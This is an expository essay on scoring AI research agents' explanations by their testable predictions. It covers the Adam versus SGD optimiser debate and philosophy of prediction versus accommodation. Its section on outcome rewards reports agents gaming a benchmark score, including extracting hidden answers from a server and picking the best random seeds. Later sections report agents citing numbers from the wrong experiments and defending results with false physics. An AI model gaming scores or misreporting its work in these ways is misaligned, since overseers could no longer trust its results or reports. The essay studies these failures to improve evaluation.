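# Scoring scientific explanations by the testable predictions they make

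## Why an explanation needs a score of its own

Scoring scientific explanations by the predictions they make is a proposed way to evaluate, and perhaps to train, AI systems that do research. These systems, called research agents, are large language models that run in a loop with tools. They propose an idea, write code, run experiments, read the output and choose what to try next. A machine-learning project run this way ends with a method (such as a new recipe for training a model), a measured result (usually a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems) and an explanation of why the method has its effect. The explanation must be specific enough to imply what other experiments would show.

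Most evaluations of research agents check only the result, which is reasonable if nobody wants to use the method elsewhere. But a result covers only the models and data that produced it. Anyone applying the method to a larger model or a different kind of data has to rely on the explanation to judge whether it will still work. A false explanation can badly mislead them without lowering the original result.

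### What an outcome reward checks

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt a task many times, giving each attempt a numerical reward, and adjusting the model to make attempts with high rewards more likely. It does not push the model to improve features of an attempt that don't affect the reward. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) describe two natural sources of reward for research tasks, a benchmark and a language model that judges the agent's work. An outcome reward is a benchmark reward in this sense, because it is computed from a measured result. Falck and colleagues used a judge for their own agent, partly because the improvements agents find by optimising for a benchmark tend not to generalise.

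How far a single number can carry an agent is clearest in a 2026 experiment at the AI company Anthropic, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe in detail. The research problem was weak-to-strong supervision: how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. It serves as a small-scale stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher was a language model with half a billion parameters, the student one with four billion, and in the main version of the task the student had to pick the better of two chat replies. The score, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the distance between teacher and ideal student that a training method covers:

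PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy of a student trained on the true answers − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher gets 60% right and a student trained on the true answers would get 80%, a method that brings the student to 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing findings on a forum, reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents didn't have the true answers, but they could send predictions to a remote server as often as they liked and get back a PGR each time. The score therefore guided their search, much as a reward guides a model during training.

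Results elsewhere were mixed. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a companion summary, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which the agents had used to develop it. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production infrastructure, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect their set-up was at fault, and they tried only one method, so this is weak evidence against the agents' ideas in general.

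The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and told the student to choose it without consulting the teacher. On coding, where the task was to judge whether a program was correct, agents ran the programs against tests to get the answer. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best. Others extracted hidden answers from the server by flipping one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but new patches to the environment led to new exploits.

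An agent can also give a false explanation of a method that doesn't cheat. One such method, which the agents called Overlap Density (PGR 0.75), ranks training examples by how well the weak teacher's label fits the strong model's internal representation of the example, then trains on the top half, with the two classes balanced. Perhaps it works because labels that fit the representation are more often true. Perhaps most of the gain comes from the class balancing, or arises because the ranking also favors moderately uncertain examples. The PGR is 0.75 whichever explanation is right, so an agent that gave a wrong one would get the same score.

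Wen and colleagues call a problem outcome-gradable when a measurement like PGR is enough to judge whether a solution is good, and they note that most of today's alignment research (research on making AI systems behave as intended) is not outcome-gradable. Anthropic makes the same distinction between "crisp" and "fuzzier" tasks, and its August 2026 follow-up kept to crisp tasks, with benchmarks for ten kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers who checked the agents' ideas could still understand them. But Wen and colleagues expect that optimising only for outcome rewards would lead to ideas people can hardly verify, and they say that science would then be "no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing".

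### Does good reasoning come along with good results?

This may matter in practice, because an agent that can find a strong method may often not understand it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this from more than 25,000 agent runs in eight domains. The domains ranged from molecular simulation, where the steps are well defined, to identifying unknown ions in a solution, where the agent has to form hypotheses and choose tests that separate them. The agents combined three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) with two scaffolds, the surrounding programs that prompt the model and pass its commands to the tools.

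For a sample of the runs, they then turned the written record into a graph. They labeled each step as, for example, a hypothesis, test, evidence or judgment, and drew arrows to show which step drew on which. In 68% of the records, the agent collected a result and never used it, which appears in the graph as an evidence node with no arrow leading out. The agent left at least one hypothesis untested in 53% of the records and never revised a belief in 71%. Contrary evidence led to a new hypothesis in only 26%. In one record, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule. It requested a list of the structures that matched the formula and received twenty, including the correct one, but then guessed structures one at a time without using the list.

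The 68% should be interpreted with care because Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the runs, including its own, although human experts who checked 25 records agreed with it about 96% of the time. Unused evidence was also most frequent (82%) in the well-defined workflow tasks, where agents did best, and much more frequent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (81%), the strongest of the three models, than for GPT-OSS-120B (35%). Claude also made more tool calls, and an agent that collects more results has more chances to leave one unused. An unused result is therefore not always harmful. The low rate of revision is harder to excuse, and it fits the paper's conclusion that evaluating outcomes alone cannot detect such failures.

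Those models date from 2024 and 2025. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) reports a more direct test. It used 18 questions about gene activity in single cells and edited the data behind them in two ways, so that the evidence for the right answer was either missing or pointed to a different answer. Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. Only 41% of their answers were correct on the original data and also responded properly to both edits. In one run, the agent reported that the gene it needed was absent from the data but still gave that gene as its answer, and the benchmark marked it correct.

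Recent agents sometimes report evidence against their own ideas. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, describes an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol that acknowledged that its method missed its efficiency target and did worse on all three materials chosen to test transfer. The reporting was honest, but the agent wrote its paper around these results instead of returning to the method, and the refutation did not lead to a better idea.

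### Explanation in, score out

The proposal is to give the explanation its own score. In the simplest form, an explainer (a model or a person) writes down why a method works. A forecaster (another model or person, or the explainer again) reads the explanation and predicts experimental results that neither of them has seen. Someone then runs the experiments, and the explanation scores higher the closer the predictions are to the results.

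The runner-up method from the Anthropic experiment shows what such predictions could look like. Wen and colleagues attribute its failure on coding to its heavy reliance on the strong student's own untrained guesses, which are much poorer on code than on mathematics. Suppose the agent had written this explanation down beforehand. It would have implied that replacing the student's guesses with random ones should remove the gain, which an ablation (an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method) could test. It would also have implied that the method would transfer to mathematics and fail on coding, and both could have been checked within days. Instead, the researchers offered the explanation after they had seen the failure. It may well be true, but nobody had used it to make a prediction that could have turned out wrong.

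Someone other than the explainer should control the experiments, or at least trace the numbers back to their source. Of 135 papers that agents wrote for *Into the Unknown*, only 21 passed the benchmark's integrity check. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the submissions. They found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. An explanation scored against such numbers could gain or lose credit for reasons unrelated to its quality.

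*Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published version of the whole procedure. It compares a forecaster that saw only a description of the planned experiment with the same forecaster when it also had an agent's explanation. The agents' explanations brought no confirmed improvement, but a note the researchers wrote themselves, describing a mechanism they knew to be true, reduced the forecaster's error. So the procedure can detect a good explanation, at least in a simple artificial task.

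### Three meanings of disguised curve fitting

Curve fitting is matching outcomes using regularities in past data, without identifying what produces those outcomes. The main objection to the proposal is that a prediction score might reward curve fitting presented with an explanation that plays no part in making the predictions. This objection covers three different failures, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

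A forecaster who has seen many similar experiments may forecast well even if the explanation contributes nothing. An experienced engineer can often guess that a small change in regularisation (a penalty that discourages a model from memorising its training data) will make a small difference, and adding a theory does not improve the guess. Ning and colleagues found something close to this in one of their studies. Agents made 111 explicit forecasts of whether a change would help or hurt. All but two predicted improvement, and 65 were right. Always predicting improvement would have got 64 right, but anyone who saw only the agents' 65 correct forecasts might credit their theories. To detect an explanation that adds nothing, a score must count only the improvement over a baseline forecast made from the description of the experiment alone.

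Subtracting the baseline forecast's score does not help if the explanation contains the answers, because copied answers also improve on the baseline. An explainer that has already run the ablations can include their results, phrased as though they followed from a mechanism, and the forecaster only has to copy them. This is a practical concern because the agents of Wen and colleagues usually ran extensive ablations while improving their methods. Even without results from the exact experiment, an explainer can list fitted values for many similar cases, and the forecaster can interpolate between them. As a check on their forecaster, Ning and colleagues gave it the exact value in each of 144 cases, and its error was lower every time. A bare number contains no reason, yet it would beat any honest explanation on this kind of score. Judging an explanation therefore depends on which outcomes the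 explainer could have known and whether the text gives a reason from which they follow.

An explanation can also contain no copied answers, contribute to the forecast, and still be false. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, asked coding agents to distinguish muons from electrons in a simulated detector in ice, using the arrival times of the light the particles give off. Three of the five agents that received no hints computed the fraction of light arriving in the first 20–25% of each event's own time span. Ten metres from the detector, this measure separated the particles well, at 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents explained the difference by a sharper burst of early light from electrons. Their own data showed the opposite, with muons delivering 0.37 of their light in the first nanosecond and electrons 0.17. The measure worked at ten metres because electron events contain far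 more light, so a few late arrivals stretch the time span and most of the light falls within its first quarter. At 25 metres, the measure was 0.51 for both particles.

A forecaster using the false explanation would have done well at ten metres and failed at 25. Eulig found that agents defended a right-looking result with wrong physics in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 3 of 8 runs with two other models. These runs come from a single simulation and are too few to estimate a general rate, but they show that capable agents produce such explanations without any training towards a prediction score.

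Only a test outside the range where the false mechanism happens to work can expose it, and where that range ends is not obvious in advance. Wen and colleagues took the standard precaution of setting aside test data unlike the training data. For mathematics they used problems from a different source, and for coding they used harder problems from the same source. Methods that exploited accidental patterns in the data passed both tests too, because the patterns appeared in both the training and test data.

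## Turning an explanation into predictions that can fail

To find where a false mechanism stops working, we need to work out what the explanation implies about experiments that nobody has run yet. Take the claim that Overlap Density works because labels that fit the strong model's representation are more often true. No measurement can contradict the claim as stated. It becomes testable when someone specifies what to change, what to hold fixed, what to measure and which result would count against it. Suppose we rank the examples at random instead of by fit, keep the classes balanced and retrain the student. If the claim is right, most of the gain should disappear. The experiment is worth running because it would distinguish this explanation from the alternative that the gain comes from class balancing, in which case most of it should survive.

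### Ablation, transfer and failure conditions

The random-ranking experiment is an ablation. In machine learning this is usually the easiest kind of test to run, since it takes one extra training run with existing data and code. The typical loophole is to predict only the direction of the change. Researchers tune the parts of a method to work together, so removing almost any of them makes the result worse, and a prediction of "worse" will usually be right whatever the explanation. The explainer therefore has to predict the size of the change, or name a part whose removal will make no difference. Another loophole is the choice of replacement, since an explainer can pick one that does badly for unrelated reasons. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) collected 230 ablations from 83 machine-learning papers and found that 59% modified a component instead of removing it, often with several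 valid alternatives.

A transfer prediction names a new setting in which the method should still help, because the setting has whatever the mechanism needs. Testing it takes more work, because someone has to obtain the data, retune both the method and its competitor, and often train a larger model. A researcher can make the prediction too easy to pass by choosing a very similar setting, which may share the accidental pattern that the method exploits, as the test sets of Wen and colleagues did.

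A failure condition is a setting in which the explanation implies that the method will stop working. Such settings may not occur naturally, so researchers sometimes have to build one, which can take more thought than computing time. Researchers can avoid a real test by hedging the prediction ("may be less effective on some tasks"), which only precise wording prevents. They can also avoid one by choosing a setting so hard that every method fails in it, so the condition should also require that a competing method still work there.

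### Why Adam trains transformers better than gradient descent

All three kinds of prediction appear in a long-running dispute about optimisers, the rules that update a network's parameters during training. Gradient descent calculates how the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) changes with each parameter, and moves each parameter downhill in proportion to that gradient. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients:

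SGD: new value = old value − α × g

Adam: new value = old value − α × m ÷ √v

Here α is the step size, g is the gradient on the current batch, m is a running average of recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. Without the averaging, m ÷ √v is +1 or −1, so every parameter moves by the same amount, in a direction determined by the sign of its gradient. Researchers call this simplified version sign descent.

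Adam usually reaches a much lower loss than SGD on transformers, the networks behind current language models, but the difference tends to be small on the convolutional networks long used for images. In 2020, one group of researchers attributed this to noise in the gradients. The error in a batch's gradient has heavy tails on language tasks, meaning that it is occasionally far larger than expected from a bell curve, while its distribution stays close to a bell curve on image tasks. A few very inaccurate gradients would harm SGD more than Adam, which scales large gradients down.

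Larger batches give more accurate gradients, and a batch containing the whole training set has no sampling error. If this account is right, the gap between SGD and Adam should therefore shrink as batches grow and mostly disappear at full batch.

In *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on two image tasks and three language tasks. On Penn Treebank, a small text dataset, they increased the batch size from 16 sequences to 26,520, or 99.85% of the data. They tuned the step size separately for each batch size and repeated each run with three random seeds. A full-batch run takes far fewer steps per pass through the data, so they also compared the optimisers after similar numbers of steps (3,320 with batches of 16 and 3,200 at full batch).

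The gap between Adam and SGD grew as the noise fell, because Adam made more progress per step while SGD's progress per step hardly changed beyond a certain batch size. The other two language tasks showed the same trend. Sign descent sometimes did worse than SGD with small batches, but it closed most of the gap to Adam at full batch, where there was no sampling noise.

The test had limits. On WikiText-2, another text dataset, the full-batch run lasted only 320 steps, so the results may describe only the beginning of training. Those steps took 8 to 10 hours, and a hundred times as many would have taken over a month. On CIFAR-10, an image task, SGD improved with batch size as much as Adam did. The researchers also allowed that heavy-tailed noise might still matter in small batches. But the noise explanation predicted the wrong direction of change on transformers, the networks it was meant to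 explain.

### The class-imbalance account

A year later, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, proposed a different cause. In ordinary text, the k-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. A few words are very common, and thousands of rare ones together make up much of the text. A language model learns to predict the next word, so each word acts as a class, and rare classes have small gradients. In a simplified problem with one parameter per class, gradient descent reduces a parameter's distance from its best value as follows:

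distance after t steps = (1 − α × p)^t × initial distance

Here p is the class's share of the data. The step size α cannot go much above 1 divided by the share of the most common class, or training becomes unstable. Suppose the most common word makes up 10% of the text and a rare word 0.01%. With α = 10, gradient descent learns the common word in one step, but the distance for the rare word shrinks by only 0.1% per step and takes about 700 steps to halve. The sign descent update does not depend on p, so rare words learn as fast as common ones.

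If this explanation is right, it makes a transfer prediction that adding class imbalance to image data should produce the gap in networks that normally don't show it. The researchers took MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images in each of ten classes, and added 10,240 new classes of five images each by stamping small barcodes on copies of the digits. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the half of the data in rare classes, while Adam made progress on both halves. To check whether the barcodes were just hard to read, the researchers also trained on the barcoded images alone, where all classes are the same size, and both optimisers reached negligible error within 200 steps. On subsets of ImageNet, a dataset of photographs, SGD and Adam did about equally well when classes were the same size, but SGD fell behind when the frequency of the kth most common class was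 proportional to 1/k.

The account also implies that imbalance should not slow gradient descent when the inputs are nearly orthogonal, because the model then learns each example independently of the others. When the researchers generated artificial inputs of this kind, the slow progress on rare classes disappeared. Another prediction, that giving rare classes more weight in the loss should help SGD, was only partly confirmed. Weights of 1/√p helped consistently, but weights of 1/p brought no improvement on some problems.

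Most of these experiments took two to eight hours, and the largest took three days on one high-end processor. The whole project, including preliminary experiments, used about three years of processor time. The same people wrote the explanation, chose the tests and published everything together, so a reader can't tell which predictions came before the results. They did not claim that imbalance was the only cause of the gap.

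Later work has supported the 2023 result and complicated the 2024 one. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), using batches of 64, 256 and 1,024 sequences. They tuned SGD's momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. SGD matched Adam at the smallest batch size and fell further behind as batches grew. It also beat Adam in two larger runs, one with 410 million parameters and batches of 8, the other with a billion parameters and batches of 16. Smaller batches are noisier, so the gap was smaller when there was more noise, again the opposite of what the noise account implied. The text is equally imbalanced at every batch size, so class imbalance alone doesn't explain why the gap closes when batches are small.

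In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) found exceptions in both directions. Adam kept a clear advantage on human DNA, which they encoded with only five tokens of nearly equal frequency. On a large image collection with 19,167 classes of very unequal size, a transformer could train better with SGD. They found no single factor that explained the gap across language, images, DNA and graphs. They did repeatedly see the advantage shift from SGD to Adam as the batch grew, at a batch size that depended on both the data and the network.

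Their image result also counts against a rival explanation. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) attributes Adam's advantage to differences in curvature between the blocks of a transformer, which no single step size suits. According to Zhang and colleagues, these differences aren't enough to give Adam an advantage, since SGD can outperform it on a transformer that has them. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) isolates the effect of imbalance theoretically, in a minimal language model. Such a proof can show that imbalance can produce a gap, but not how much of the gap in a real network comes from it.

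Zhang and colleagues offer a mathematical model in which the outcome depends on the gradient noise and on how sharply the loss curves. Depending on those values, the advantage may shift from SGD to Adam as the batch size changes, or either optimiser may lead at every batch size. The model allows any of these outcomes until someone measures the values, so it makes a risky prediction only if the measurement comes before the training run.

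### Auxiliary assumptions

An explanation never implies a result by itself. Anyone who predicted from the noise account that the gap would close at full batch also assumed that the researchers had tuned both optimisers well, that training lasted long enough and that the datasets were typical. Let H be the explanation, A these auxiliary assumptions and O the predicted outcome. The prediction has the form "if H and A, then O", so when O does not occur, it follows only that H and A are not both true. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. An explainer whose predictions are being scored can therefore keep H after any failed prediction by giving up part of A.

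In 2023, a defender of the noise account could have made two such excuses. Kunstner and colleagues had fixed momentum at 0.9, which may be too low for SGD, and their full-batch runs were short. The second excuse has some substance, because Srećković and colleagues found that SGD keeps catching up with Adam if it gets more steps. But they also tuned momentum, trained for longer and still saw the gap widen with batch size, so neither excuse is enough to defend the account. Checking this took two years and a separate team, which is too long to wait for a training reward.

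Some excuses for a failed prediction can themselves be tested. When weights of 1/p failed to help SGD, Kunstner and colleagues replied that such heavy weighting changes the objective, so progress on the new loss may not carry over to the original. If so, SGD and Adam should do about equally well on the reweighted loss, and milder weights should help more reliably. The researchers report finding both. In the 2023 work, they suggested that SGD did well on CIFAR-10 because of batch normalisation, a kind of layer in that network, but left this as a guess. A scorer could treat the two excuses differently by restoring credit only after an excuse has led to a successful prediction of its own.

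Fixing the assumptions beforehand is better still. The written prediction can specify the data, the model size, the length of training and the tuning budget, and it can include a control like the balanced barcode data. The test is void if the control fails, but if the control works and the prediction is wrong, the explanation loses credit. This leaves less room for excuses, but it can't remove them all because nobody can list every assumption. Zhang and colleagues used one setting for both of Adam's running averages so that Adam and SGD would have comparable tuning budgets. This was a sensible choice, but it affected the result. Adam came closer to SGD when they tuned the two averages separately at batch sizes near one.

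### Who derives the predictions

The class-imbalance account did well on most of the tests its authors chose but had problems in settings other people chose, so its score would have depended heavily on who picked the tests.

The explainer knows the mechanism best and can derive consequences an outsider would miss, but it also gains from choosing tests its explanation is likely to pass. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a system in which an agent proposes hypotheses, gives each a probability, tests them and updates the probabilities, while a registry records every change. The registry allows the agent to declare a hypothesis supported only at 0.8 or above and refuted only at 0.2 or below. The agent, built on GPT-5.5, studied which crystal structures a simulation model prefers in three families of compounds. It refuted some plausible ideas, including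 a textbook mechanism that fell from 0.50 to 0.14 and the refinement that replaced it, which fell from 0.58 to 0.18. However, every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended up supported. The researchers point out that the agent may have been confident only when it had good reason, or may not have tested those hypotheses severely enough. Readers can't tell which from the registry, because the agent also chose the tests.

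A third party has no stake in the result but has to work out what to test. Abramovich and Chechik measured how well language models do this for ablations. In one task, a model read a paper up to the end of its method section and proposed ablations, and a panel of models compared these with the ones the authors had run. In another, it read a full submission and looked for missing ablations. The best system found 45% of the reference ablations on average. On ten papers where people also tried the first task, people scored 0.65 and the best model 0.42 on a measure that combines how many reference ablations were found with how many proposals matched one. The reference list doesn't include every good test, but this explains little of the shortfall. Of 105 proposals by GPT-5.4, 58 matched the list and only 7 of the others were valuable.

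Human reviewers make better third parties. In 41 of 50 submissions where a reviewer requested a missing ablation, the authors accepted the request as valid. The optimiser dispute suggests that a proponent of a rival explanation may be even better, because they have a reason to look for a setting where the explanation being tested fails.

The remaining option is a fixed template with the same questions for every explanation: which part matters, where the method should transfer, and where it should fail. This makes scores comparable and prevents an explainer from leaving out the failure condition. But a template will miss consequences specific to one mechanism, such as the effect of orthogonal inputs, unless whoever fills it in understands the explanation.

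### Theorizer and backtesting

Theorizer combines a template with a third party and has run at a larger scale than any of the work above. Jansen, Clark and colleagues built it to write theories from published papers (*Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, 2026). Given a question, the system retrieves up to 100 papers, extracts the relevant results into a common format, and has GPT-4.1 write and revise a set of theories. A theory usually contains one or two laws, each with its supporting evidence and a scope that gives its conditions and exceptions. The researchers produced 2,856 theories from 100 questions about AI and language processing, drawing on 13,744 source papers.

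One of the laws is that adding simulated classmates and assistants to tutoring programs built on language models increases students' engagement, motivation and sense of social presence, compared with a single tutor. Its scope is schools and universities. One listed exception is that social presence may help learning less in individual or test-driven tasks.

A language model then uses a fixed schema to derive about five predictions from each law. Each prediction includes the measurements that would normally reveal the effect, descriptions of what would support or contradict it, and a strong test requirement, which is the comparison a paper must report to count as a test. For the tutoring law, one requirement is that a paper systematically vary the diversity of roles and measure engagement or social presence for each arrangement. Without such a requirement, any paper in which several simulated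 characters did well might count as support.

Running experiments for thousands of laws would be too expensive, so the researchers used backtesting. They generated the theories from knowledge available up to June 2025 and tested them on papers published from July to December. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each paper supported a prediction, contradicted it or had no bearing on it. The evaluation covered 2,983 laws and 4,554 papers in 16,713 comparisons and cost about $0.39 per law.

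The precision of a prediction is the number of papers that support it divided by the number that support or contradict it. A law's precision is the average over its predictions, leaving out those with no evidence. Recall, used here in an unusual sense, is the share of laws with at least one prediction tested in a paper, whatever the result. The researchers compared laws that GPT-4.1 wrote from memory with laws it wrote from retrieved papers. In each case, they asked it for either accurate or novel theories.

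| Instruction and source | Precision | Laws with any test | Predictions with any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, from memory | 0.88 | 45% | 20% |
| Accurate, from papers | 0.90 | 51% | 24% |
| Novel, from memory | 0.34 | 4% | 1% |
| Novel, from papers | 0.61 | 16% | 6% |

Reading the literature made little difference to precision when the model aimed for accuracy, perhaps because it mostly wrote laws that were likely to hold anyway. The difference for novel laws is much larger but less certain, partly because the 0.34 is based on only 34 laws and the 0.61 on 121. GPT-4.1's knowledge ended in June 2024, so the retrieved papers also gave it up to a year of newer results, which may explain some of the improvement. Negative results often go unpublished, which probably raises all four precision figures.

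The tutoring law shows how loose a match can be even with a strict schema. Its precision was 1.0, but all the evidence in the published example came from one of the 14 papers examined. That paper varied the number of simulated characters and measured the students' level of thinking. The judge accepted it, although it did not obviously meet the requirement to vary roles and measure engagement or social presence. Students did better with up to four characters and worse with more than six. The judge counted the rise as support for the prediction that more varied roles help, and the fall as support for the prediction that too many characters hurt. Because the law didn't specify how many characters would be too many, almost any curve that rose and then fell would have satisfied both predictions. None of the 14 papers tested the prediction about test-driven tasks, which was the law's failure condition.

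### Rewarding laws that nobody has tested

Low recall would be a serious problem if backtesting supplied a training reward. If a law earned 1 point when later papers supported it and nothing when they contradicted or ignored it, a law written for accuracy from retrieved papers would average about 0.51 × 0.90 = 0.46 points, and one written for novelty about 0.16 × 0.61 = 0.10. These estimates count each tested law as a single test. Training would push the model towards safe laws on popular topics, mainly because other researchers run experiments there. Subtracting a point for each contradicted law would widen the gap, to 0.41 against 0.04. Novel laws written from memory would then average slightly below zero, so the model would score higher by writing nothing.

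Leaving untested laws out of the average avoids penalising them for the lack of tests, but a model could then protect a doubtful law from contradiction by making its predictions so specialised that no paper would ever test them. The model's own confidence can't replace the missing tests. For novel laws, GPT-4.1 estimated the chance of being right at 0.67 from memory and 0.76 from papers, well above the observed 0.34 and 0.61. For accurate laws, its estimates were slightly too low. The estimates were least accurate where there was the least evidence, although Jansen and colleagues note that the few published tests of novel laws may not be representative.

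The alternative is to run the tests instead of waiting for someone to publish them. This is more practical in machine learning than in most sciences, since many of the optimiser experiments took less than a day. The reward then depends on whoever runs the experiments. Jansen and colleagues cite an earlier automated system, CodeScientist, whose discoveries passed an expert's code review and replication only 30% of the time. If an agent of that quality ran the tests, predictions would often fail because of a bug in the experiment rather than a fault in the explanation.

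## Which correct predictions earn credit, and how much

Theorizer's precision figure counts every correct prediction equally, so an unsurprising law earns as much credit as a surprising one. A score meant to reward explanation must give surprising laws more. It also needs a rule for results the explainer already knew, since anyone can write an explanation that fits those. Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century about how much known results should count, and much of that argument applies to scoring.

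### Prediction and accommodation

Scientists accommodate a result when they fit a theory to it after learning the result. Predictivism is the view that a result supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if the theory's author accommodated it.

The best-known argument for preferring predictions is in Karl Popper's lecture *Science* (1957). Popper recalls that when he was a student in Vienna, admirers of Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler saw confirmations of their theories everywhere. He imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler's theory could explain both men's actions by feelings of inferiority, since the first needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt the rescue. Because the theory fits both cases, neither one supports it.

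Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only when it comes from a risky prediction, one that we would have expected to fail if we didn't have the theory. He drew this from the example of Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that the sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, about twice what classical physics predicted. Astronomers could check this by photographing stars near the sun during the eclipse of 1919, and if the stars had not shifted, the theory would have been wrong.

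According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Popper held that scientists should tentatively accept a theory that has survived its tests, but he did not think that passing them made the theory more probable. Scoring goes further, because it adds up a theory's successes and counts the total as support.

Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory did not explain, and Einstein's explanation of the shift seems to be strong evidence for general relativity. The simplest rule, which gives credit only for results that nobody knew when the theory appeared, would exclude this evidence. In *Theory-Confirmation and History* (2006), John Worrall asks why old evidence should always count for less when the order of discovery may be an accident. He defends a version of use-novelty, the idea that a result can fully support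 a theory, whatever its date, if nobody needed it to construct the theory.

Worrall's main concern is theories that people adjust after the fact. A creationist who believes that God made the world in 4004 BC can explain fossils by adding that God put skeleton-like patterns in the rocks. The enlarged theory implies exactly the fossils we have found, but they give no reason to believe in the creation. Physicists do something similar for good reasons. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp, so they measure the fringes the light produces behind two slits and calculate the wavelength from them. In both cases, Worrall argues, the data support the detailed version of the theory only if we already accept the general version, and they give the general version no support.

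The general version of a theory can gain support if the detailed version predicts something else. For example, once physicists know the wavelength of sodium light, they can use the wave theory to predict the pattern it will produce through a single slit. A theory can also gain support from a result that follows from it with hardly any added assumptions. Mars sometimes seems to move backwards across the sky. Astronomers who followed Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre, and to reproduce this motion they had to give Mars an extra circular motion of the right size and speed. In Copernicus's system, Mars seems to move backwards whenever the Earth overtakes it, so Worrall counts the backward motion as a genuine prediction of that system, even though people had known about it for centuries.

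A research agent could easily end up in the creationist's position. Suppose it claims that a training method works by filtering out wrong labels, then sees its results and adds that the method fails when more than 30% of the labels are wrong. Those results support the 30% figure if the filtering account is true, but they don't support the filtering account. If the same figure correctly predicts where the method fails on a second dataset, the filtering account earns some credit.

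### The reply that only logic counts

The economist John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, people who propose a hypothesis before they see the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that reason makes the hypothesis stronger. A lucky guess gets no extra support from coming before the data. On this view, support depends on what the theory implies, what the data are and what else we know, not on when the theory was proposed.

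Votsis (2013), in *Objectivity in confirmation*, also wants to keep accidents of history out of the assessment of evidence. He points to two letters in which Einstein wrote that he had used Mercury's orbit to choose between versions of his theory. If the use of a result mattered in itself, finding such letters in an archive could weaken the evidence for general relativity. Two scientists could also reach the same theory by different routes, and the same data would then support it for one of them and not the other. Worrall accepts much of this. In his account, credit depends on whether the theory needed the data, which is a question of logic, and the history is only a clue to the answer.

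Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, focuses on the test rather than the theory's history. She calls a test severe to the extent that a false hypothesis would be unlikely to pass it. Suppose a teacher calculates from her students' exam scores that their average is 1121. She has built this hypothesis entirely from the data, but it has passed a very severe test, because a false average would not match the scores. So a blanket rule against using the same data to build and test a hypothesis is too strict.

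Mayo's account also shows when accommodation goes wrong. One study compared many infant experiences, such as nursing and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting, and found several strong correlations, but with so many comparisons, some were likely to appear by chance. If each of 20 independent comparisons has a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one will is 64%. A hypothesis that someone picks from those correlations afterwards would have passed whether or not it was true. An agent that runs fifty ablations and then explains the three most striking results has the same problem.

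Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the difference between prediction and accommodation to overfitting. Real data contain noise, so a good theory almost never fits them perfectly. A theory that fits better than it should has captured the noise as well as the pattern and will do worse on new data. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it lacks a safeguard against overfitting.

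They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds her theory on the first part and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie builds hers on all of it. If both propose the same theory, the history adds nothing. It also adds nothing if we can calculate how much each theory risks overfitting. One way to do so is the Akaike information criterion:

score = log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version) − number of adjustable parameters

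Each extra parameter is therefore worth adding only if it raises the log-probability by more than 1. But if we don't know what the theories are or how the scientists built them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

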